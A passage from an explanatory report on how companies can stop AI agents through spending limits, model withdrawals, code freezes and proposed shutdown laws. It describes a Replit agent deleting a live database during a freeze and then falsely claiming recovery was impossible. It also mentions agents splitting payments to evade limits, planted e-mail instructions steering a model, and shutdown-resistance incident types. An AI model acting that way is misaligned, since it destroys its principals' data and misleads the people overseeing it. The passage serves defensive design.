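| Model and computing charges | Calls to the model, the rented server | The harness, or a limit at the provider | Calls in progress; the server, until someone shuts it down |
| Purchases and payments | Supplier payments, refunds | The payment gateway | Payments past their commit points |
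| Commitments | A yearly subscription to a parts catalogue | Approval before an agent signs anything | Every instalment until the contract ends |

Commitments are easy to overlook. If an agent signs a 12-month contract at £200 a month, the first bill is for £200, but Tarnside owes £2,400 in total. Blocking the company card in the second month stops the payments but does not cancel the debt. A spending limit should therefore count the full £2,400 when the agent asks to sign.

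### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

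The program, called a router, split each customer order into smaller orders and was supposed to stop once these had filled the original. A technician had missed one of eight servers during an update, and the old code on that server kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

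Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The loss came from these positions.

The unwanted trades collected in an account that Knight had capped at $2 million, but nothing connected the cap to the router. If the positions built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The router kept running for another 45 minutes.

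Knight relied on people to notice problems and react. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

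Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading, and one attempt made the problem worse because they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group if they lost too much money, but it had no similar control for the router. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

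### Limits before the order

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. It requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed a pre-set total, both for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes or duplicates.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) interprets this to mean that the broker's system must automatically reject an excessive order before it reaches the exchange. The staff say it isn't enough to send the order and immediately try to cancel it ("chase and cancel"), because the order could trade first. They also expect each order to count against the limit when the broker submits it, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders.

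The broker may raise a limit after it has blocked orders if the circumstances justify doing so, but it should record its reasons. These answers are the staff's views and don't have the force of the rule. The rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC asked for comments on extending it, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

The European Union has similar requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how to apply them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader can override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it, even by splitting the order into smaller pieces. An agent could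 get around a poorly designed payment limit in the same way. If Tarnside's gateway refuses any payment above £500, an agent could pay a £2,000 invoice in four parts, so the gateway should also limit the total for each invoice.

ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders and compare the total with the original order, specifically to prevent loops. This check would have caught the fault at Knight as soon as the router exceeded its first customer order. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA's 2024 review found that most firms had checks before trading, but the checks varied and weren't always robust.

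### Cancelling what is already out

Limits don't help with orders that are already waiting at an exchange. Article 12 of the EU regulation therefore requires a "kill functionality". Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, which reproduces the text, lists the article as applicable since January 2018 with no known changes. ESMA's 2026 briefing still relies on the article.

A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any trading venue, including the orders of a single trader, trading desk or client. To do this, it must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Tarnside's mission labels aren't precise enough for this, so each queued payment should also name the agent that requested it.

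ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) lets a trading firm use a mixture of switches and written procedures instead of one button, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A company with separate systems for card payments, bank transfers and cloud services could apply the same test to its own stop. The stop would fail that test if three managers had to agree before all spending could be halted.

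As with a mission stop, the firm has to block new orders before it cancels the waiting ones. If its systems have failed, it may not be able to cancel them at all. Under the handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, trading venues must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member can't for technical reasons. Tarnside's nearest equivalent to a trading venue is its bank, so staff should know in advance whom to call and what the bank can block.

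### What cloud budgets block

Many cloud "budgets" are closer to soft blocks, because they send a message and let the spending continue. The message can also arrive late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. A user on its help forum, AWS re:Post, quotes the company's warning that costs may pass the threshold before AWS sends any notification.

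| Feature | What happens at the limit | How current the cost data are | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget with alerts | Sends a notification | Typically 8–12 hours between updates | Everything |
| AWS budget with an action | Can apply a policy that denies new resources | The same | Resources already running |
| Google Cloud budget with alerts only | Sends a notification | Actual costs usually appear within a day, sometimes later | Everything |
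| Google Cloud spend cap | Blocks new use of one service in one project | Faster estimates for some services, but not instant | Calls in progress, fixed resources, subscriptions |
| Google Cloud budget that switches off billing | Ends every service in the project | Delayed | Nothing in that project |

The action in the second row is an example from AWS. Faster data are sometimes available at extra cost. Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) says the data company's customers can now have their budgets updated every hour, which increases the computing cost of the budget.

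Google's spend caps are the clearest example here of a budget that blocks use. They have been in public preview since July 27, 2026, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a post on a Google partner's blog. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says they cover four services, including the Gemini API, which programs use to call Google's models. Customers can also cap Gemini spending in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. If both caps are set, the one that receives the cost data first blocks the Gemini API for the whole project.

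A spend cap covers only one service, so an agent that can't call Gemini may still run up charges elsewhere. The cap also lifts automatically at the start of the next month. If an agent was stuck in a loop and its harness is still retrying, spending then resumes even if no one has looked into the fault. If someone lifts the cap early, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Moving the project to another billing account also lifts an active cap.

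Customers who want a complete stop can use a budget notification to switch off billing. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to set up a small program that does this. It warns that spending can still exceed the budget because cost data is delayed. If the program runs in the project whose billing it switches off, it shuts itself down along with everything else. The page's Python sample starts in simulation mode, in which it logs "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" and leaves billing on. This is sensible for a first test, but the program cannot stop spending until someone changes the setting.

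Cloud providers have good reason not to block everything by default. A web shop that spends 5% more than planned on a busy day would much rather pay the bill than go offline. Knight's errors, by contrast, also hurt others in the market. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. An agent's model calls mostly cost its owner money, but its payments can hurt suppliers and customers, so the case for a hard limit is stronger for payments.

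### The cost of a late stop

The amount that agents can spend after reaching a limit is roughly

$$\text{overspend} = r \times (t_m + t_d + t_e) + C$$

where $r$ is the rate of spending, $t_m$ is the metering delay (until the cost shows up), $t_d$ is the decision delay (until a person or program orders the stop), $t_e$ is the enforcement delay (until the stop takes effect), and $C$ is the charges already committed.

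Suppose 40 agents each spend $3 a minute, or $120 a minute together. If the cost data arrive 8 hours late, they can spend

$$120 \times 480 = \$57{,}600$$

before anyone finds out. A counter in the harness or gateway that is only 5 seconds late reduces this to $10, plus the cost of calls in progress. If each agent has one call running and each call costs at most $0.50, that adds up to $20.

The table shows what happens if a person has to approve the stop and takes 20 minutes to do so. It leaves out calls in progress and assumes that the stop takes effect at once.

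| | Cost data 8 hours late | Counter 5 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| A program stops the agents | $57,600 | $10 |
| A person decides after 20 minutes | $60,000 | $2,410 |

The 20 minutes hardly matter when the data is late, but they account for nearly all of the cost with the fast counter, so a company that pays for better metering should also automate the stop. Knight's delay was also in the response. Its senior staff saw the positions at the opening, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do.

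The formula assumes a constant spending rate. If agents can start sub-agents, the rate may rise before the bill arrives, so the calculation should use the highest rate the system allows. This is another reason to limit the number of agents that can run at once.

### Layered budgets for agents

A single monthly limit can't tell a busy month from one agent stuck in a loop. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets at several levels, which the system checks before each call:

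- A limit for each cycle of the agent's work catches a single runaway loop.
- A limit for each task catches a request that takes far more work than it should.
- A limit for each day catches high spending spread over many tasks.

For example, Tarnside could allow £2 for each support ticket and £100 a day for all of them. An agent that got stuck on one ticket would stop at £2. If a model change raised the cost of every ticket to £0.50, no single ticket would look unusual, but the daily limit would stop the work after 200 tickets.

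Amazon also recommends limiting how many tools an agent can call and how much text it can accumulate. An agent usually sends its whole working context to the model with every call, so it pays for old text again and again. If each call adds 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge), then after $n$ calls the agent has paid for

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens, ignoring any discount for repeated text. Ten calls use 55,000 tokens, while 100 calls use about 5 million, which is 92 times as much. A limit on the number of calls therefore gives only a rough idea of the cost.

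The system can slow the agents down before a budget runs out. Amazon suggests this for heavy but normal use and reserves cutoffs for runaway sessions. Slowing the agents also limits overspending when cost data arrive late. If the 40 agents' combined spending drops from $120 to $30 a minute, 8 unnoticed hours cost $14,400 instead of $57,600.

Amazon recommends placing these limits at a gateway, outside the agent's own loop. The advice is sound, but the page is built around Amazon's own products and reports no tests.

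### Reserving money before each action

Even a spending counter that updates instantly can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents share a budget of $1,000 and have spent $900 of it. Agent A is about to spend up to $70, and agent B up to $60. If both check the budget at the same moment, they each see $100 left and go ahead, so together they may spend $130.

The solution is to reserve the money before acting, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. A ledger, which is ordinary software outside the agents, approves a request for up to $q$ dollars only if

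$$S + H + q \le L,$$

where $S$ is the money already spent, $H$ is the money on hold for other actions and $L$ is the limit. The ledger has to check the balance and place the hold as one step that no other request can interrupt. When the action is complete, the ledger records the real cost and releases whatever is left of the hold.

| Event | Spent | On hold | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $900 | $0 | $100 |
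| A asks for up to $70; approved | $900 | $70 | $30 |
| B asks for up to $60; refused | $900 | $70 | $30 |
| A's purchase costs $55 | $955 | $0 | $45 |
| B finds a cheaper option and asks for up to $40; approved | $955 | $40 | $5 |
| B's purchase costs $40 | $995 | $0 | $5 |

SEC staff describe the same principle when they say that an order counts against the limit when it is submitted. The ledger removes the metering delay from the formula because it counts the money before the agent spends it. It also covers calls in progress, since each already has a hold.

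This works only if the system knows the highest possible cost in advance. For a purchase, the ledger can use the price plus delivery and tax. For a model call, the harness can set a maximum length for the reply. If a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 tokens of input and at most 4,000 of output needs a hold of

$$0.02 \times 5 + 0.004 \times 25 = \$0.20.$$

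Some costs will still exceed their holds, for example because an exchange rate has moved. The ledger has to record the real amount even if this takes the total over the limit, and then reject new requests.

A timeout shouldn't end a hold, just as it doesn't count as an acknowledgement in a mission stop. If an agent crashes after sending a payment, the ledger keeps the hold until the payment gateway confirms what happened. This can tie up money for hours, which is inconvenient but doesn't break the limit. The ledger doesn't check whether a purchase is sensible, so a payment that a mission repeats on resuming will pass if enough money is left.

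A company can avoid a shared ledger by giving each agent its own allowance. The SEC accepts this for brokers, which may set separate limits for each exchange as long as these add up to the overall limit. With 40 agents and $1,000, each would get $25. No agent has to wait for the others, and the limits still work if the connection between agents fails. But one agent may run out of money while the other 39 have plenty. A shared ledger seems better for large, occasional payments, and separate allowances for the thousands of small model calls in between.

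### What a spending stop must let through

A spending stop that blocks every transaction can prevent a company from reducing its losses. When Knight stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars of positions and had to make more trades to get out of them. A stop for agents should likewise allow steps that reduce what the company owes, such as canceling queued payments, returning goods or ending a subscription before it renews.

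These exceptions have to be narrow. Some cancellations carry a fee, so the gateway should compare the fee with the cost of doing nothing and send expensive cases to a person.

A spending stop should always let supplier refunds through, but they shouldn't automatically make room for new spending. Suppose a faulty agent keeps ordering a £400 wheel and sending it back. Its net spending stays close to zero, while Tarnside pays for delivery every time. AWS lets customers choose whether a budget includes refunds. Leaving them out is safer for a stop, because the total then only goes up. The stop also blocks agents from paying refunds to Tarnside's customers. Those customers are still entitled to their money, so staff need their own way to pay urgent refunds.

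The stop must also leave enough money for a safe shutdown. An agent may need a final model call to record unfinished work, the logs need storage, and the program that carries out the stop has to keep running. Tarnside should keep that program and the logs in a separate account, so that reaching the agents' spending limit can't switch them off.

Google advises customers to set a cap slightly below the most they can afford. The overspend formula shows how far below. If the 40 agents have an absolute limit of $1,000, a counter that is 5 seconds late and calls in progress worth up to $20, and a safe shutdown costs $50, the cutoff should be

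$$1{,}000 - 10 - 20 - 50 = \$920.$$

With a reservation ledger, only the $50 for the shutdown must be set aside from the $1,000 budget, so the cutoff could be $950. If cost data arrived 8 hours late, no cutoff would protect the budget, because the agents would spend all of it in less than nine minutes.

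## Stopping deployment: a model withdrawal and a code freeze

A spending limit won't stop an agent from breaking a live website, because a bad change may cost nothing to make. Preventing that requires a stop on deployment. "Stopping deployment" can mean blocking the release of changes to a live system, such as a new checkout page or a new version of an agent. It can also mean withdrawing a model or an agent version that people already rely on.

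A release stop and a withdrawal are not interchangeable. Suppose Tarnside discovers at noon that the version of the refund agent released that morning pays customers twice. A release stop would leave that version running, so the double refunds would continue. A withdrawal would end them, but an agent could still release another bad version in the afternoon.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

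On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either one, wherever they lived.

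Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon had called officials the evening before about a way around the safeguards. An official said the government then spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* relays that a company spokesperson also told Politico there was a deadline.

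The models stayed available past that deadline. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To measure when the stop took effect, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. A call just before 9:58 p.m. succeeded and the next, at 9:59, failed. His access therefore ended more than four and a half hours after the directive and about nine hours after the reported phone call.

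Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but argued that the order was disproportionate. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new model in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

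Anthropic's later tests support part of this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code exploiting one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

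A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Outsiders can't settle whether the stop was necessary, because the government didn't publish its evidence and most of the counter-evidence comes from Anthropic. How the stop worked is much better documented.

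### No narrower than the system's distinctions

A system can stop a particular group of users or models only if it can distinguish that group from the rest. The government wanted to stop one group of users. Anthropic could withdraw two models and keep the others, but it couldn't stop only that group because it couldn't identify users by nationality.

Suppose a system can sort its users, or its transactions, into groups $G_1, G_2, \ldots, G_n$ but can't see any differences within a group. If $T$ is what someone wants to stop, the narrowest stop that is certain to cover all of it is

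$$\text{stop}(T) = \text{every group } G_i \text{ that contains at least one member of } T.$$

Anthropic had no reliable information on its users' nationalities, so it could not separate the foreign nationals from its other users. Guessing from users' locations would have missed foreigners living in the US and blocked Americans abroad.

The models came back along lines that Anthropic could enforce:

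| Date in 2026 | What was available | How Anthropic could draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Neither model, for anyone | By model |
| June 26 | Mythos 5, for approved US organizations | By customer |
| July 1 | Fable 5, worldwide, on Anthropic's own services | By service; the big cloud platforms were to follow |

More than 100 organizations were on the June 26 list, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too, so the list was easy to enforce without checking anyone's citizenship, but it may still have been unfair. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organization, complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen the companies.

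The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the worldwide return of Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier is a much narrower stop than a withdrawal, but it wasn't available on June 12. Anthropic says it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Perez points out that this restoration came in stages and depended on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restore a system.

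Withdrawing a model from only some users can require people to prove who they are. When Anthropic introduced identity checks, Gizmodo reported that some people speculated the company could use them to readmit users who proved they were US citizens. Others worried about having to identify themselves to use an essential online service.

The distinctions useful to Tarnside are easier to make. If a new version of the refund agent goes wrong only on orders paid by gift card, the gateway can block just those refunds, provided each refund request includes the payment method. If the request contains only an amount and an account number, Tarnside has to block all refunds. Every action should also carry the version of the agent that requested it. Two copies of the refund agent may be running different versions, and without the label staff can't withdraw one version and keep the other, or find the refunds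 the bad version has already made.

An agent's version includes its model, prompt, harness code and tool settings. To withdraw a version, Tarnside stops giving it new work, ends its running copies or lets them finish under supervision, and blocks further releases of it. The last step is easy to forget, but without it a release pipeline may restore the withdrawn version during a routine update.

Like any other block on a model, withdrawing it doesn't stop running commands or queued payments. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 only because it ran on servers that the company and its cloud partners controlled. The maker of an open-weights model can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

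### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

The freeze consisted only of instructions, which nothing in the software enforced. Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reported from his screenshots. According to SaaStr, he had also given it eleven warnings in capital letters. The app used one database for both testing and live use, and the agent could change it directly. SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time.

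The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the false report, the loss could have been permanent.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin and his company. The Stack notes that he didn't publish his full prompts, that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, and that "production" may overstate the status of a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

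| What Lemkin wanted | July 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| No changes during the freeze | An instruction to the agent | A planning mode, in which the agent builds nothing until the user presses a button |
| Approval before each change | An instruction to the agent | Enforced for changes to the structure of the live database |
| Live data out of the agent's reach | Not enforced | Enforced; the agent can only read a copy |
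| A way to recover the data | Available, despite the agent's denial | Available for a limited time |

The separate databases are the most important change. According to Replit's documentation, the agent works on a development database and can't modify the live one. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that could remove live data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. If Lemkin's app had worked this way, the live records would have survived even if the agent had ignored all eleven warnings. The protection covers only the database that Replit manages, so it wouldn't help if an app kept its live data elsewhere and the agent had the password.

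The planning mode is a weaker way to enforce a freeze. According to Tessl, which makes AI coding tools, the agent proposes a plan and starts work when the user presses "Start Building". This keeps the agent from changing code while someone is thinking aloud, but a colleague who doesn't know about the freeze can press the button. SaaStr also doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze.

### An enforced release stop

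Lemkin's agent deleted the data without releasing anything, so blocking the "publish" button would not have saved the database. A release stop has to cover every route by which an agent can change the live system. At Tarnside it would take five steps:

1. Withdraw release permission. The credential service revokes the agents' right to publish through the release pipeline, along with any direct access to the live servers. The support agents still need to update individual orders, so the live database keeps accepting those updates but refuses bulk deletions and changes to its structure.

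2. Hold the queue. Changes that someone approved before the freeze wait, including those scheduled for the night. If a release has reached only some of the servers, an engineer has to complete or reverse it. Knight Capital's loss began with a half-finished update of this kind.

3. Block configuration and prompt changes. A setting can change a price or switch on a feature without any new code. For an agent, one edited line in the prompt, such as a refund limit raised from £50 to £500, can matter more than a month of programming. The same goes for its list of tools and any saved instructions it reads when it starts. The harness should also request a fixed version of the model. If it asks for whichever is newest, the agents may change during the freeze although nobody at Tarnside has released anything.

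4. Keep an emergency path for people. If someone finds a security hole in the shop, the repair can't wait. A named engineer receives a credential that works for one specified change and expires within the hour, and a second person approves the change. An agent may write and test the repair, but no agent's credential opens this path. The path lies outside the scope of the stop from the start, just as cancellations lie outside a payment stop, so nobody has to override anything.

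5. Check. A test agent tries to publish a harmless change, edit a prompt and alter the structure of the live database, and all three attempts should fail. The pipeline also computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the exact contents, of the live code, settings and prompts. If the fingerprint changes during the freeze and no emergency repair explains it, a route is still open.

Lifting the stop needs care too. If 12 changes have piled up and Tarnside releases them all at once, a new fault could come from any one of them or from any of

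$$\frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 66$$

pairs that don't work together. It is safer to release them one at a time and to test each against the current live version, which an emergency repair may have altered.

### Returning to an earlier version

The faulty refund agent is still live after the release stop is in place. Going back to yesterday's version is a separate step and, in practice, another release. Under Replit's current system, restoring the live database to an earlier moment doesn't restore the app. According to Replit's documentation, the user has to roll the app back and publish it again. A freeze that blocked every release would therefore block the rollback too, so the emergency path has to allow rollbacks.

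Restoring an earlier version of an agent also involves more parts than restoring a web page. Neon, a database company that worked with Replit, says that when a user previews a version from three days ago, the system copies the database as it was then, loads the matching code, and resets the agent's memory to the same point. If Tarnside restored the refund agent's code but left its memory unchanged, the old version might still follow an instruction that the faulty one had saved.

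Going back can fail, for example, when the new version has changed the format of the data. Suppose it replaced the single field "refund status" with separate fields for the card and the gift card. The old version would look for a field that no longer exists and crash. Tarnside could restore the old data as well, but at 40 orders an hour, going back three hours would erase 120 orders. A Replit rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to restore it, and even then it restores only the development database. This avoids such losses but can leave the old code running on data in the new format.

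The usual precaution is to change the data format in two releases. The first adds the new fields and keeps the old field up to date, so both the old and new versions of the software can read the data. The second deletes the old field days or weeks later, when nobody expects to return to the old version.

The earlier version may also depend on a model that is no longer available. If Tarnside had moved its agents to Fable 5 on June 10 and found a fault a week later in a newer version built on another model, going back to the June 10 version would have produced only errors. Each saved version should list the model it needs, and someone should check regularly that the model still responds to requests.

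Missions half done under the new version are harder to handle. Suppose the new invoice agent marks an invoice "part-paid" after sending a deposit. The old version doesn't recognize this status, so it treats the invoice as unpaid and pays it in full. Checking the gateway's list of paid invoices may not prevent this, because the second payment is for a different amount. If the fault doesn't affect the half-done missions, Tarnside could let them finish under the new version and send new missions to the old one. If it does, staff should stop the affected missions and complete them by hand, using the gateway's records.

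Replit keeps the history needed to restore a live database, but only for 7 days on its cheaper plan and 28 days on the others, according to its recovery guide. If nobody notices a fault for a month, there may be no version from before the fault left to restore.

### When users depend on a withdrawn model

Anthropic's customers had little time to prepare on June 12. Willison had read the announcement by 9:01 p.m., when Fable 5 was still working, and lost access less than an hour later. According to a notice to developers reported in AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions in Anthropic's own products would start on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, while sessions already using Fable 5 would end in an error. Programs that called Fable 5 directly also got an error. Willison received a message recommending Opus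 4.8, but he wasn't switched to it automatically.

Withdrawing a model is a nuisance for someone chatting with it, but it can stop an agent partway through a task, such as after sending a refund but before recording it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security executives who advise companies to list which business processes depend on which models, plan a fallback for the most important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. They sell security products, but the advice is sensible, and the list takes little work to make. One of them, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, adds that small companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

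A fallback version is a complete agent, with another model and a prompt adjusted to it, that the company has tested in advance. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the 19 days, so a company with a tested Opus version could have kept working. A fallback from a second provider would also let it keep working if all of Anthropic's models became unavailable. Without a fallback, staff under pressure may switch to any available model and use it with customers before testing it.

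Switching to a substitute model automatically can be risky. The new model may misread a prompt written for the old one, use tools differently or respond differently to a request to stop. Even models from the same company differed widely in the stop tests by Biyani and colleagues. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.2% of refunds wrong with its usual model and 1% with the substitute. At 360 refunds an hour of up to £50 each, the hourly loss could rise from £36 to £180. If the system doesn't report the switch, nobody will know why the loss has risen.

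Automatic substitution can also defeat the purpose of a withdrawal. If Tarnside withdraws a model because a planted instruction in customer e-mails is steering it, the replacement will read the same e-mails and may follow the same instruction. If Tarnside is worried that the provider leaks data, sending the data to a second provider may expose it further. The harness can distinguish a deliberate withdrawal from an outage only if the error message or a list of active stops identifies it.

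Since July, Anthropic has substituted models automatically in a more limited way. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 receives it instead and the user gets a notice. This works well when a person reads the answer, but in an unattended mission the notice may reach only the harness. The harness should therefore at least record the model change and pause before the next payment.

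McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warns that businesses shouldn't expect the restored models to have the same safeguards and access terms as before. Switching back to a restored model can therefore require as much testing as switching away from it.

Tarnside could decide agent by agent:

| Agent | If its model is withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Order-lookup agent | Switch automatically to the tested fallback, with permission only to read |
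| Reply agent | Switch automatically, but a person approves each e-mail |
| Refund agent | Pause; staff pay urgent refunds and decide whether to start the fallback |
| Payment agent | Pause; a clerk checks the 16:00 batch |
| Patch agent | Wait, unless a security repair is urgent |

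## Stopping the whole system: proposed shutdown laws and OpenAI's pause rule

A company that loses one model can switch to a tested fallback, but a global stop leaves it with no agents, so staff or ordinary software must do any work that can't wait. A global stop makes sense when the fault could be anywhere, for example when someone has stolen the key used to issue every agent's credentials. People tend to hesitate to order one because it is so disruptive. In 2026, lawmakers and OpenAI tried to decide in advance who must act and when.

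### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Tarnside is far too small to be covered, but the provider of its model might be.

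The Department of Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from processing requests.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But the bill puts throttling, which means slowing a system, outside the four, in a second list, of milder measures that the department only has to consider requiring. That list also includes disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would hurt a customer like Tarnside least, and the bill leaves them to later rules.

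The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, on determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
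- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

Three of the four require no damage, so the threshold is lower than the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the sponsors' announcement suggests. But an emergency order would require an incident that has already happened, and evidence that one is about to happen would not be enough.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that all four also exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The sponsors cited the attack when they introduced the bill on July 23, although their draft is dated July 13,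 before the attack became public.

The company would carry out a shutdown order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developers' servers. The company would also preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance itself, for instance by inspection. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

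A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the stop would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court. This is sensible in an emergency, because the company must stop first and argue afterwards. But the bill doesn't set out what a company must show before it may restart, or who decides.

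### What the other measures require

| Measure | What it does about stopping | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would oblige large developers to maintain shutdown capabilities and obey emergency orders | Introduced July 23; not law |
| AI Emergency Button bills | Would keep people in control of complex AI, according to the House sponsor | House bill introduced September 24; the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill on September 16 |
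| California executive order | Asks experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs | Issued in September; creates no stop by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Requires that people can interrupt high-risk AI systems | Law since 2024; the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet |

The dates for the Emergency Button bills come from ITPro. The House bill's sponsor is the Republican Tom Kean Jr.

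California's order covers the most advanced models and calls for independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. A firmer 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

The EU provision, the only binding one of the four, calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Perez objects that it leaves open hard questions such as who may press the button, when, and what counts as a safe state. At Tarnside, a halted refund agent is safe if nobody is waiting for money, but less safe if it has recorded a refund it never sent.

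A fifth proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act of September 9, is closer to Tarnside's own problem. It aims to help organizations find and stop agents inside their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). ITPro reports that the bill would have the US standards agency NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling agents.

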